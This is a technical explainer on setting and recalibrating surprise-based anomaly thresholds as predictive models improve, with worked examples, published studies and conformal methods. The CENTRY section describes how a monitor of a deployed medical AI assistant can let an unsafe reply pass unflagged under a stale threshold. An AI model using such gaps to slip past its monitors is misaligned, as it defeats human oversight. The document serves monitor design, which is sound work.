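# Surprise thresholds in monitoring: how they should change as predictive models improve, and how drifting baselines hide errors

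## What is a surprise threshold and what is it for?

A surprise threshold sets how improbable an event must be, according to a predictive model, before a monitor raises an alarm. The model assigns probabilities to what may happen next. The monitor converts the probability assigned to what actually happened into a score and compares it with the threshold. Engineers like this method because it doesn't need a list of possible faults. Any event with a low enough probability under the model triggers the alarm, including failures nobody anticipated.

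In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) trained robots with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a "world model" (a network that predicts what the robot will observe next) alongside the policy that picks the robot's actions. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. They repeatedly used it to predict the next 16 time steps and compared the predictions with what followed. When they raised gravity by 50% under a simulated walking figure, the figure dropped to its knees and the prediction error rose with each fall. When they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error jumped, then returned to its earlier level once the craft had steadied itself. An error above a set limit could trigger an emergency stop.

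### From probability to surprise

The surprise of an event x, measured in nats, is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gave it. An event with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, heads on a fair coin has 0.69 nats, an event at 1% has 4.61, and an event at one in a million has 13.8. A threshold of 3 nats therefore flags every event to which the model gave a probability below e⁻³, or about 5%. Because surprise is a logarithm, the surprises of independent events add. Two independent events at 1% each have a joint probability of one in ten thousand and a joint surprise of 9.21 nats, so a monitor can total the surprise over a whole episode.

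This is called Shannon surprise, or "surprisal", after Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in neuroscience and neighbouring fields. Many monitors, including Domberg and Schildbach's, score the prediction error, the distance between the predicted and observed values, without using probabilities. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that if the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, squared error and Shannon surprise always rise together, so a limit on one can be converted into a limit on the other.

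The equivalence fails when the width varies. An error of 3 units has a surprise of 5.4 nats if the model predicted a standard deviation of 1, and only 2.5 nats if it predicted a standard deviation of 3. A monitor that looks at the raw error treats both events alike. (For continuous quantities the formula uses a probability density, so the figures depend on the unit of measurement and can even fall below zero. Only comparisons in the same unit mean anything.)

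### The part of surprise that no model can remove

If a machine produces normal parts 90% of the time and odd ones 10% of the time, at random, a model with exactly those probabilities has a surprise of 0.105 nats at each normal part and 2.303 at each odd one. The average, 0.325 nats per part, is the entropy of the machine's output, which is the surprise that remains even when a model has the true probabilities. A cruder model that assigns 70% and 30% averages 0.441 nats. The extra 0.116 nats comes from using the wrong probabilities and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true probabilities.

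The split holds in general. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm gives

average surprise = Σ P(x) ln [1/Q(x)] = Σ P(x) ln [1/P(x)] + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

where the first sum on the right is the entropy of the world and the second is the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Improving the model can bring average surprise down to the entropy and no further, so a perfect model of an uncertain world still has surprising days.

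*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies this identity to language models and adds that the floor depends on the information the model receives as well as on the world. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from facts that exist but are missing from the input, and supplying them, for example by retrieving a document, lowers the floor. Other uncertainty remains because the task has no settled answer, as in creative writing. For a machine monitor, adding a sensor would play the same role as retrieving a document.

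In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes on images, video, text and mathematics. For most of these, they found that average surprise follows a constant plus a removable part that shrinks as the model grows. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was 3.12 nats per token, where a token is one colour value of one pixel. On their fitted curve, a model with a million parameters averages about 3.22 nats and one with a billion about 3.14. The larger model has four fifths less removable surprise, but its total surprise is less than 3% lower. Reading the constant as the entropy of the images assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly.

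A better model can make rare events more surprising, which average surprise doesn't show. In the machine example, the surprise of an odd part is 1.20 nats under the crude model and 2.30 nats under the perfect model. This effect is one reason a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next.

Bayesian surprise uses the same divergence to measure how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* illustrates how this differs from Shannon surprise with a television example from Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi. Each frame of random static is one improbable pattern among a vast number, so Shannon surprise stays high for as long as the static lasts. Once the viewer has concluded that the screen shows static, further frames change no beliefs and Bayesian surprise drops towards zero. Bayesian surprise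 is one of a family of measures that take learning into account, but computing it requires the full set of beliefs, which many monitors do not have.

### What an alarm is about

The same comparison serves two purposes, and an alarm means something different in each.

Sometimes the purpose of measuring surprise is to test the predictive model. High surprise is then evidence that the model does not fit events. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), for example, a situation counts as unforeseen once an agent's surprise exceeds a threshold, meaning that the agent's past experience is no longer enough to predict and respond to it. The agent then switches from its learned habits to deliberate planning. In a footnote, the paper describes the threshold as "in general" an adaptive parameter.

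Other systems use a model's predictions to check a separate system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that predicts how a deployed AI system will interact with its environment. When the prediction and the observed behavior don't match, the monitor estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model inside the watched system best explains the mismatch. An alarm here is evidence of a fault in the watched system, provided that the monitor's own model is sound.

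Domberg and Schildbach's robot tests show how easily a fault in the robot can be confused with a change in the world. In one test, they imitated a defective actuator by tripling the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow joint, and the smoothed prediction error rose from around 0.4 to around 1.0. In the gravity test, the error came from a change in the world while the robot still worked properly. They treat both kinds of error as warnings that the policy may be unreliable. This is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that a policy trained on the same data as the world model will struggle in the same situations. They acknowledge that their method detects abnormal situations without interpreting them.

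The distinction matters most after an alarm, when someone has to decide whether to retrain the model. Retraining it on the new events is sensible if the model is at fault, but if the monitored machine has broken, retraining on its output stops the alarm without fixing the machine.

### False alarms, detection and two kinds of calibration

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of faulty events, or faulty episodes, that raise one. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

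Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fault shifts the curve up by 2. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 64% of faulty events. Raising it to 2.33 cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% but also cuts the detection rate to 37%. No threshold gives both a 1% false-alarm rate and a 64% detection rate. Achieving both would require faulty events to score above normal ones more reliably. If the fault shifted the scores by 3, for example, the threshold of 2.33 would catch 75% of faulty events. The model and the score determine which pairs of rates are possible, and the threshold selects one of those pairs.

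A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 events are faulty and the fault shifts scores by 2, the 1% threshold produces about 100 false alarms and about 4 true ones. Operators who have to investigate every alarm will want a much lower false-alarm rate, but they will then miss more faults.

The detection rate is also harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because measuring it requires known faults. Atarmla (2026) observes in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that when nobody ever learns which alarms were right, a monitor can enforce a guarantee only on false alarms. Even then, an operator can count only the total number of alarms, which approximates the number of false ones only while real faults are rare.

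"Calibration" has two senses in this field, and neither implies the other. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen one time in ten. A threshold is calibrated when it yields the false-alarm rate its designer intended.

When one number is drawn fairly from a thousand, a model that gives each number a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated. But every possible draw has a surprise of 6.9 nats, so a threshold of 3 nats raises an alarm every time. The "about 5%" attached to that threshold is the probability of a single event, not a false-alarm rate.

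Conversely, a badly calibrated model can still be used with a threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate. Suppose a model predicts a sensor reading with a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 2. Under the model's probabilities, errors beyond 5.15 units should occur less than once in a million readings, but they occur in 1% of readings. An operator who has recorded enough normal readings can set the limit at 5.15 units and get the intended false-alarm rate of 1%.

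This is why designers usually set thresholds from a baseline, a record of scores from normal operation, instead of reasoning from the model's probabilities. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) sets the limit five standard deviations from the average reconstruction loss (a form of prediction error) in the normal environment. The resulting false-alarm rate depends on how the scores are distributed. On a bell curve, fewer than one normal event in a million would lie that far above the average, but for some distributions the share could reach nearly 4%. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a simple threshold check on the grounds that the errors of a fully trained world model stay largely flat over time. Both methods depend on the baseline staying stable.

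### Three reasons for surprise to shift

Baselines move for three reasons: the predictive model improves, the world drifts harmlessly, or a fault occurs. In the decomposition of average surprise, each of these changes P or Q. A better model changes Q and shrinks the divergence. Benign drift, such as a change of season or new habits among users, changes P. It can raise or lower the entropy, and it tends to add divergence too, because the model was trained on the old P. A fault can change either one, P if it is in the watched machine or Q if it is in the model, as with a bad update.

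The machine with 10% odd parts averages 0.325 nats of surprise per part under a perfect model. If a bad update makes the model assign 70% probability to normal parts and 30% to odd ones, the average rises to 0.44. It also rises to 0.44 if the model stays the same and the share of odd parts grows to 15.3%. A monitor that keeps the individual scores can distinguish these two cases, because an odd part scores 1.20 nats in the first and 2.30 in the second. But if only the share of odd parts changes, the scores can't show whether the cause is a new, acceptable batch of raw material or a worn bearing.

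Atarmla turns this into a short theorem. Each score is the sum of a drift, a fault and random noise, and the monitor must keep its false-alarm rate below some level for every drift that it has to tolerate. Suppose it has to tolerate any constant drift between −1 and +1. If a fault adds 2 while the drift is −1, the scores are centred on +1 and have the same distribution as those from a healthy system with a drift of +1. No rule can therefore raise an alarm more often in the faulty case than in the healthy one, however long the monitor runs.

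The argument is elementary, as Atarmla grants, and it has a limit that matters in practice. If the background were at 0 instead of −1, the same fault would push the scores to +2, outside the tolerated range, where a monitor might catch it. A fault that adds only 1 can hide even without background drift. Getting around this requires information from outside the scores. That is easy to get for a new model version, because the operator knows the day it was installed, but somebody has to open the machine to tell whether the raw material or the bearing is responsible.

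## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model improves?

If an operator installs a better predictive model and leaves the threshold alone, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate both change, and each can rise or fall. The outcome depends heavily on whether the operator defined the threshold in terms of prediction error or surprise, as a worked example shows.

### The same fault under an old and a new model

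Suppose a model predicts a sensor reading, and in normal operation its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 units. The operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.576 standard deviations from the centre, so the threshold is 2 × 2.576 = 5.15 units in either direction.

The same limit can be written in nats. If the model predicts a standard deviation s, the surprise of an error e is

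surprise = ½ ln(2π) + ln s + e²/(2s²)

For e = 5.15 and s = 2, this gives 0.92 + 0.69 + 3.32 = 4.93 nats. With the old model, the operator can enter either version with the same result, because an error exceeds 5.15 units exactly when its surprise exceeds 4.93 nats.

Now a fault adds 4 units to every error. The errors then average 4, and a reading raises an alarm only if chance adds another 1.15 units, or 0.58 standard deviations. The old monitor therefore catches 28% of faulty readings.

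The operator then installs a better model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and which predicts that figure correctly. It still can't foresee the fault, which adds the same 4 units as before. The results depend on what the operator does with the threshold:

| Model and threshold | Error that triggers an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold set for 1% | 5.15 units | 1% | 28% |
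| New model, stale threshold of 5.15 units | 5.15 units | about 1 in 4 million | 12% |
| New model, stale threshold of 4.93 nats | 2.83 units | 0.46% | 88% |
| New model, threshold reset for 1% | 2.58 units | 1% | 92% |

With the stale error threshold, the better model makes the monitor worse. The old model's errors varied enough to push a faulty reading over the limit fairly often. The new model's errors stay close to 4, and the limit is still 1.15 units away, which is now 1.15 standard deviations. If the fault persists and the errors are independent, the first alarm comes after 3.5 readings on average with the old model and after 8 with the new one.

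Detection gets worse only for faults smaller than the limit. A fault of 7 units puts the average faulty reading above the limit of 5.15, so smaller noise makes a reading less likely to fall below it. The threshold catches 82% of such readings with the old model and 97% with the new one. An operator who tests the upgrade only with large faults would therefore see an improvement.

False alarms don't reveal the problem either, and operators could easily mistake the drop in their number for proof that the upgrade worked. At 10,000 normal readings a day, the old monitor raised about 100 false alarms a day, while the new one, still using the old error threshold, raises about one a year.

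Resetting the threshold recovers the benefit of the better model. The fault used to shift the errors by two standard deviations and now shifts them by four, so the errors rank faulty readings above normal ones more reliably than they did under the old model, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

### Why the unit decides the outcome

When the standard deviation halves, the whole distribution of normal errors becomes half as wide, so the correct error limit falls from 5.15 to 2.58. A limit left at 5.15 is then twice as high as it should be.

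Surprise scores behave differently because the formula divides each error by the predicted standard deviation. An error of 2.576 standard deviations contributes 3.32 nats under either model. Only the term ln s changes, from 0.69 to 0. Every normal score falls by 0.69 nats, the spread of the scores stays the same, and the correct limit falls from 4.93 to 4.24 nats. Most of the adjustment has already taken place inside the score, so the stale threshold in nats is only slightly too strict. (Measuring the sensor in other units would change the 4.93 but not the 0.69.)

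The remaining mismatch grows with each improvement. If a third model halved the standard deviation again, to 0.5, the false-alarm rate at 4.93 nats would fall from 0.46% to 0.22%. An operator could avoid this by dropping the logarithm and scoring each error as a number of predicted standard deviations. The limit would then be 2.576 for every model, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%.

Both scores rely on the model to predict its own spread correctly, whereas the raw error doesn't use that prediction at all.

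### When the predicted spread is wrong

Suppose the new model's errors keep their standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5. Its forecasts are as accurate as before, but it is overconfident. Under the formula, an error of 1.53 units is now enough to reach 4.93 nats, and 12.5% of normal readings have larger errors than that. The monitor catches 99% of the faulty readings, but at 10,000 normal readings a day it raises 1,250 false alarms instead of the 100 the operator planned for.

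The score without the logarithm needed no adjustment when the model really improved, but it is the most sensitive to an overconfident model. Its limit of 2.576 predicted standard deviations corresponds to an error of 1.29 units, which about 20% of normal readings exceed.

If the model instead overestimates its uncertainty, the monitor can miss most of what it should detect. If the errors fall to a standard deviation of 1 but the model still predicts 2, the threshold of 4.93 nats still corresponds to an error of 5.15 units. The detection rate is 12%, the same as with the stale error threshold. This could happen if engineers retrained the part of the model that makes the forecast but not the part that estimates uncertainty.

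Changing the threshold fixes both cases. For the overconfident model, a limit of 13.5 nats corresponds to an error of 2.58 units and restores the 1% false-alarm rate and the 92% detection rate. This works because the predicted spread is wrong by the same factor at every reading, so ranking the readings by surprise gives the same order as before. If the model were overconfident on some readings and underconfident on others, the order of normal and faulty readings would change, and no single limit could restore both rates.

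Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can produce more false alarms than the cruder one it replaces. For the machine that makes 10% odd parts, the surprise of an odd part was 1.20 nats under the crude model and 2.30 under the perfect one, which assigns odd parts their true, lower probability. With a threshold of 2 nats, switching to the perfect model therefore raises the false-alarm rate from zero to 10%, because every odd part now triggers an alarm.

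So whether a stale threshold is too high or too low depends on the score, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and how normal events are distributed.

### CENTRY's bound on the number of alarms

The question matters more when the model changes constantly, as in Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY framework, where the monitor updates its predictive model after every interaction of the AI system it watches.

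Their worked example is an assistant that looks up documents to answer clinicians' questions about medication. During an accepted baseline period, its replies were usually cautious, citing a source, expressing uncertainty or recommending that a clinician review the case. A clinician now asks about using two medications together, and the assistant answers that no special review or monitoring is needed. The monitor had given such confident, unsourced replies a probability of 4%. The surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.219 nats, above the threshold of 2.50, so the monitor flags the reply for investigation.

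A threshold of 2.50 nats flags anything with a probability below 8.2%. If a later version of the predictive model gave these replies a probability of 9% instead of 4%, each would have a surprise of 2.41 nats and pass without a flag, even though it would be no safer.

Banerjee and Raju suggest setting the threshold from the upper tail of the surprise scores in a baseline period or, if known risk events are available, by weighing false alarms, missed events and delay. They give no rule for changing the threshold afterwards, although the model that produces the scores keeps learning. An outdated threshold does limited harm in their design, because the flag only directs extra checking. The monitor estimates the risk from data, hardware and model at every step, whether or not the surprise crosses the threshold. It is not yet known how well this works in practice, because the framework has not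 been tested experimentally and the numbers in the example are illustrative.

They do prove a bound on how often a fixed threshold can fire:

share of interactions flagged ≤ (U + H)/τ

Here τ is the threshold, H is the entropy of the interactions, and U is an upper bound on the model's divergence from the true probabilities. U comes from the quantity the model maximises in training. If the environment is stable and training does not reduce that quantity on average, U cannot grow, so the bound stays the same or tightens as the model learns.

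The bound follows from Markov's inequality, which requires that scores are never negative. In that case, the flagged interactions alone contribute at least τ times their share to the average score. For instance, if 10% of interactions score 2.5 nats or more, the average must be at least 0.25 nats. The share flagged is therefore at most the average score divided by τ. Average surprise is entropy plus divergence, which is at most H + U, so the share flagged is at most (H + U)/τ.

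The condition on negative scores always holds for discrete events. It can fail for continuous measurements, as Banerjee and Raju point out.

The bound is much more informative in some cases than in others. If 96% and 4% were the true frequencies in the medication example, the entropy would be 0.168 nats. A perfect model would then have a bound of 6.7%, reasonably close to the 4% of replies that the monitor would flag. In the sensor example, where surprise is never negative, the old model's average surprise is 2.11 nats. The bound is therefore 2.11/4.93, or 43%, although the monitor's real false-alarm rate is 1%. When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

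Markov's inequality is this loose because it uses only the distribution's average, not its shape. Banerjee and Raju prove a separate result, which assumes a bell curve, for the alarms that CENTRY bases on its risk estimates. Applying the inequality from that result to both tails of the sensor errors gives 3.6%, which is much nearer the truth, but an operator would first have to check that a bell curve fits the errors.

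The bound can also fall while the number of false alarms rises. With the 2-nat threshold on machine parts, replacing the crude model with the perfect one lowers average surprise from 0.441 to 0.325 nats and the bound from 22% to 16%, but the share of parts actually flagged rises from zero to 10%. An operator who followed only the bound would think the workload was shrinking when it was growing.

The bound doesn't account for missed faults, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. In the sensor example, the new model that still predicts a standard deviation of 2 has an average surprise of 1.74 nats, so the bound improves from 43% to 35%, while the detection rate falls from 28% to 12%. Banerjee and Raju present the result as a limit on the resources that flagged interactions consume, and they state elsewhere that a harmful interaction may be statistically unsurprising. Their theorem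 on detection delay concerns the risk estimates and assumes that the monitor knows the new level of the drift from the moment it changes, so it doesn't cover detecting an unknown fault with a threshold set for an older model.

### How far do real scores move?

The sensor example halves the errors by assumption. Published evidence on how scores move as models learn or grow is more mixed.

Some designs reduce prediction errors deliberately. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, an agent that has resolved an unforeseen situation updates its world model so that similar situations will produce smaller prediction errors. Those errors also trigger the agent's switch from habit to planning, so each update changes how often a fixed threshold would trigger that switch. The paper's listed contributions cover updating the policy and the world model but do not include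 a rule for moving a threshold.

A concrete rule appears in work on video prediction for robots. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, attached a small network, a "probe", to a world model with 2.33 billion parameters. For each patch of each future video frame, the probe estimates the probability that the world model's error will stay below a threshold. During training, the threshold is a random draw from an interval, and the probe receives the drawn value as an input. The ends of the interval follow the 10th and 90th percentiles of the current errors:

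new end = (1 − η) × old end + η × current percentile

The adaptation gain η is the step size. If the lower end is 2.0, the current 10th percentile is 1.0 and η is 0.1, the lower end moves to 1.9. Liu and colleagues use a larger η early in training, to follow what they describe as an initial change in the scale of the errors, and a smaller η later, to smooth out noise.

If every error fell below a stale interval, every patch would count as "within the limit", and the probe would have no failures to learn from. The experiment is weak evidence that this happens. The world model's weights stayed frozen while the probe trained, so the interval's movement can't reflect errors shrinking as a world model learns. Liu and colleagues also found that the probe was about equally accurate with the moving interval and with a well-chosen fixed one.

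Language models allow a more direct comparison, since researchers can give the same text to models of different sizes. The effect of size on average surprise can be small, as in the image experiments of Henighan and colleagues. But a threshold sits in the tail of the distribution, and a small change in the average doesn't show how the tail has changed.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, measured the surprise of single words in short Dutch stories written for psychology experiments. They controlled how well each word fit its story. In the coherent version of one story, Megan eats a yellow apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. In the incoherent version, she has eaten only a pear, so "apple" makes no sense after "again". In monitoring, the coherent story would correspond to a normal event and the incoherent one to a fault.

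All the Dutch-only models in the study assigned higher surprise to the incoherent word. Among the GPT-type models in this group, the larger ones generally assigned less surprise than the smaller ones. GEITje, by far the largest Dutch-only model at 7 billion parameters, departed from that pattern and assigned higher surprise to the incoherent stories than the other models did. A threshold tuned on a small GPT model would tend to produce fewer alarms when applied to a larger one. Applied to GEITje, it could instead produce more alarms on the incoherent stories, which are the ones that should trigger them.

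Size can't be the whole explanation. GEITje is built on a different base model, and Takmaz and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of scale. They also tested four multilingual models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and surprise at incoherent words rose by different amounts among these, most prominently in Qwen3. Part of any difference may come from how each model splits words into pieces, because the study counts only the first piece of a split word. The main story set is also small, with 36 stories in four versions each.

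In the same stories, context can hide an error. The later "apple" has a lower surprise score when the incoherent version mentions that Megan did *not* eat a green apple than when it never mentions apples. The word is equally wrong in both cases, but the earlier mention makes it easier to predict. A threshold between the two scores would miss the error when apples had already been mentioned and catch it otherwise, and both scores vary by model.

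Takmaz and colleagues also compared surprise with how long people's eyes rested on the words. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in average and spread. A GPT model with 125 million parameters and the much larger GEITje then gave very similar results, and with both, higher surprise at the critical word went with slower reading. The two models' scores contained much the same information about readers, even though their raw scores are not interchangeable.

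That agreement is not guaranteed. Takmaz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger language models, trained on far more text, matched human reading times less well than smaller ones did. When a model predicts text better but matches readers less well, moving the threshold would not help, because the model now ranks the text differently by surprise. Neither a model's size nor its average surprise is enough to set the new threshold. The operator needs the new model's scores on events known to be normal, and preferably on some known faults as well.

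## How should the threshold be set again when a new model version is installed?

An operator who replaces a model on a known date can run the old and new versions on the same events and test the new one before relying on its alarms. This isn't possible with a model that changes every hour, which needs a threshold that changes with it. The operator should first check that the new version still scores faulty events above normal ones, because no threshold can correct a score that ranks them the wrong way round. The operator can then set the threshold using only fresh scores from normal operation.

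### Checking the ranking

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty event scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 100%, and random ranking gives 50%. If normal scores follow a bell curve and a fault shifts them up by two standard deviations, the AUROC is 92%.

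Surprise can be much worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact probability densities for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits of surprise per dimension, against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the unfamiliar images were less surprising by about 2,300 nats per image. The same reversal occurred in two other types of model. It was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

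*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow on this pair of collections. This means that in about 94% of pairs of one photograph and one house number, Glow scores the house number as more normal.

This can happen because average surprise is the sum of the data's entropy and the model's divergence from the data. The model never saw house numbers, so its divergence from them is large. But house numbers are simple pictures, and if their entropy is low enough, the sum is still lower than for the photographs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) bases a remedy on a related decomposition. The method raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, and it restored the expected order on ten pairs of data sets.

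A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density depends on how engineers record the data. Suppose a reading x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that high readings are more common. A perfect model then gives a surprise of 1.61 nats at x = 0.1 and −0.59 nats at x = 0.9, so the low reading looks more anomalous. If engineers store x⁴ instead of x, they lose no information, but they squeeze the low readings closer together, which raises the density there. A perfect model of the stored values gives the same low reading a surprise of −3.91 nats and the high one 0.48 nats, so the high reading now looks more anomalous.

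Le Lan and Dinh also show that recoding the data can make its density equal everywhere, so that no point can be ranked as more anomalous than another. They conclude that anyone who detects anomalies by density relies on assumptions about the representation and should state them. Their argument applies to continuous data, because relabelling discrete events doesn't change their probabilities. An upgrade that changes how continuous inputs are scaled or encoded can therefore reorder the scores, even if both versions fit the data perfectly.

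A monitor can also raise an alarm when surprise is unusually low. Le Lan and Dinh describe this as a typicality test, which compares the average surprise with the entropy and flags a large gap in either direction. For 3,072 independent readings, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total surprise is usually about 4,359 nats, give or take 39. If every sensor freezes at zero, the total falls to 2,823 nats, the lowest possible value. A two-sided threshold would easily catch this drop, which an upper threshold alone would miss.

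The two-sided test fails when an unfamiliar input has an ordinary amount of surprise. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that the typicality test gave some photographs of faces very low anomaly scores when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. The paper also tests a 2020 correction that adjusts surprise for image complexity, and finds severe failures when the model was trained on faces.

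The reversal also occurs with data other than pictures. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a model of brain recordings on signals altered by resampling, which smooths them. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the altered signals than to the normal ones, and the highest to the most heavily altered. A surprise monitor could likewise miss a sensor fault that removes fine detail from the signal.

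The evidence is more reassuring for tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a model of the same general type as Glow on 47 tabular data sets. Its average AUROC was 86%, the highest of 14 methods, and they found the reversal to be rare. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer dimensions, usually below 100, and weaker correlations between them. However, they count a reversal only when most rival methods do better by a clear margin. They therefore exclude a data set called "yeast", where the AUROC was below 50%, because many rivals failed there too. This is a sensible way to find out whether the model is the cause, but an operator couldn't use the score in either case.

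The test set for a new version should therefore include faults that make the data simpler, such as a frozen sensor, a blank image or a smoothed signal. The operator should also check the detection rate at the intended false-alarm rate, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds. The bell curves shifted by two standard deviations have an AUROC of 92% but give only 37% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose a new version scores 80% of faults above every normal event but can't distinguish the other 20% from normal events. Its AUROC is lower, at 90%, yet it detects 80% of faults at the same false-alarm rate.

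### Setting the threshold by rank

Suppose the ranking is sound and the operator has n fresh scores from normal events. For a target false-alarm rate α, the conformal quantile sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 500 scores and a target of 1%, this gives 501 × 0.99 = 495.99, so the threshold is the 496th smallest score. A new event raises an alarm if its score is higher.

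If the new event is as normal as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 496th smallest of the old scores only if it takes one of the top five places, which has probability 5/501, or just under 1%. The calculation doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, but it does require the old and new events to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

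With 99 scores, the formula sets the threshold at the largest one, and a new normal event has a 1% chance of exceeding it. With 98, the threshold would be the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist. With fewer than 99 scores, therefore, no finite threshold guarantees a 1% false alarm rate unless the operator assumes something about the shape of the score distribution.

The guarantee holds on average over all the baselines an operator might have collected. For one particular baseline of 500 scores, the true false-alarm rate could easily lie anywhere between about 0.3% and 2%, because it depends on where five extreme scores happened to fall. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for greater precision:

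n ≈ 4/(r²α)

where r is the acceptable relative error. For a 1% target accurate to within a quarter of its value, the operator needs 6,400 normal scores. A 0.1% target needs 64,000.

Berlin also compares refinements of the rank formula and finds that they have little effect compared with this sampling error. With 50,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, a refined formula changes the estimate by about 0.6%, while the sampling error is about 28%.

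Tied scores also limit which false-alarm rates a threshold can produce. In Berlin's test data, 24 normal transactions shared the highest score, so the false-alarm rate could be zero or 0.04% but nothing in between. For the machine that makes 10% odd parts, surprise takes only two values, so the false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 10% or 100%.

The scores used to set the threshold must come from data that the new version did not train on. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low and cause too many false alarms. The readings should also be spread over time, because 500 readings from one quiet hour contain much less information than 500 from different weeks.

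Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, deal with the second problem by counting whole videos. Their robot reads industrial gauges. They trained one world model on successful inspections and another on known failures, and each model has its own threshold. They keep only the highest score from each video of about ten seconds, so the correlation between neighbouring frames doesn't matter. This leaves 45 calibration scores for one model and 37 for the other. By the rank formula, 45 scores cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 46, or 2.2%. Ho and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, because they cannot assume exchangeability. They also warn that thresholds set on earlier data may no longer fit after changes in the environment, the hardware or the operators' behaviour.

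An operator also has to translate the target false-alarm rate into a workload. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a target of 0.1% for a monitor of industrial control data. With one score every ten seconds, that means a false alarm about every three hours. According to the paper, a threshold set this way doesn't prove that attacks can be separated from normal operation.

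### Putting versions on one scale

Several rules often use the same score. A security team might log events above one level, alert someone above a second and block traffic above a third. Engineers can convert each new version's scores to a scale on which the old limits keep their meaning, so they don't have to change every rule at each release.

| Conversion | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
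| Percentile or p-value | A large fresh baseline for each version | Future normal events resemble the baseline |
| z-score | The mean and standard deviation of fresh scores | The distribution has the same shape under every version |
| Subtracting expected surprise | The model's own probabilities | The model states its uncertainty correctly, and the shape stays the same |

The p-value of a new event is the share of scores at least as high as its own, counting the event itself:

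p = (1 + number of baseline scores at or above the new score)/(n + 1)

An alarm at p ≤ 1% is the same rule as the conformal quantile. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents the p-value as the way to turn a raw score, which only ranks events, into a decision with a known error rate. However, the p-value can't distinguish between events that score above the entire baseline. With 500 baseline scores, all such events receive the smallest possible p-value, 1/501, whether they are slightly odd or catastrophic.

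Berlin converts percentiles to a scale that stays fixed across software releases. A converted score of 0.3 always means a false-alarm rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. Each release has its own conversion, fitted only to normal data. Berlin fitted one conversion to 59,706 legitimate credit-card transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. The 1% limit flagged 1.02% and the 0.1% limit flagged 0.10%, but the result at 0.01% rests on just 13 transactions. The test used one detector and one split of the data. It shows that the conversion works for a given model, but it did not test the scale across a series of real releases.

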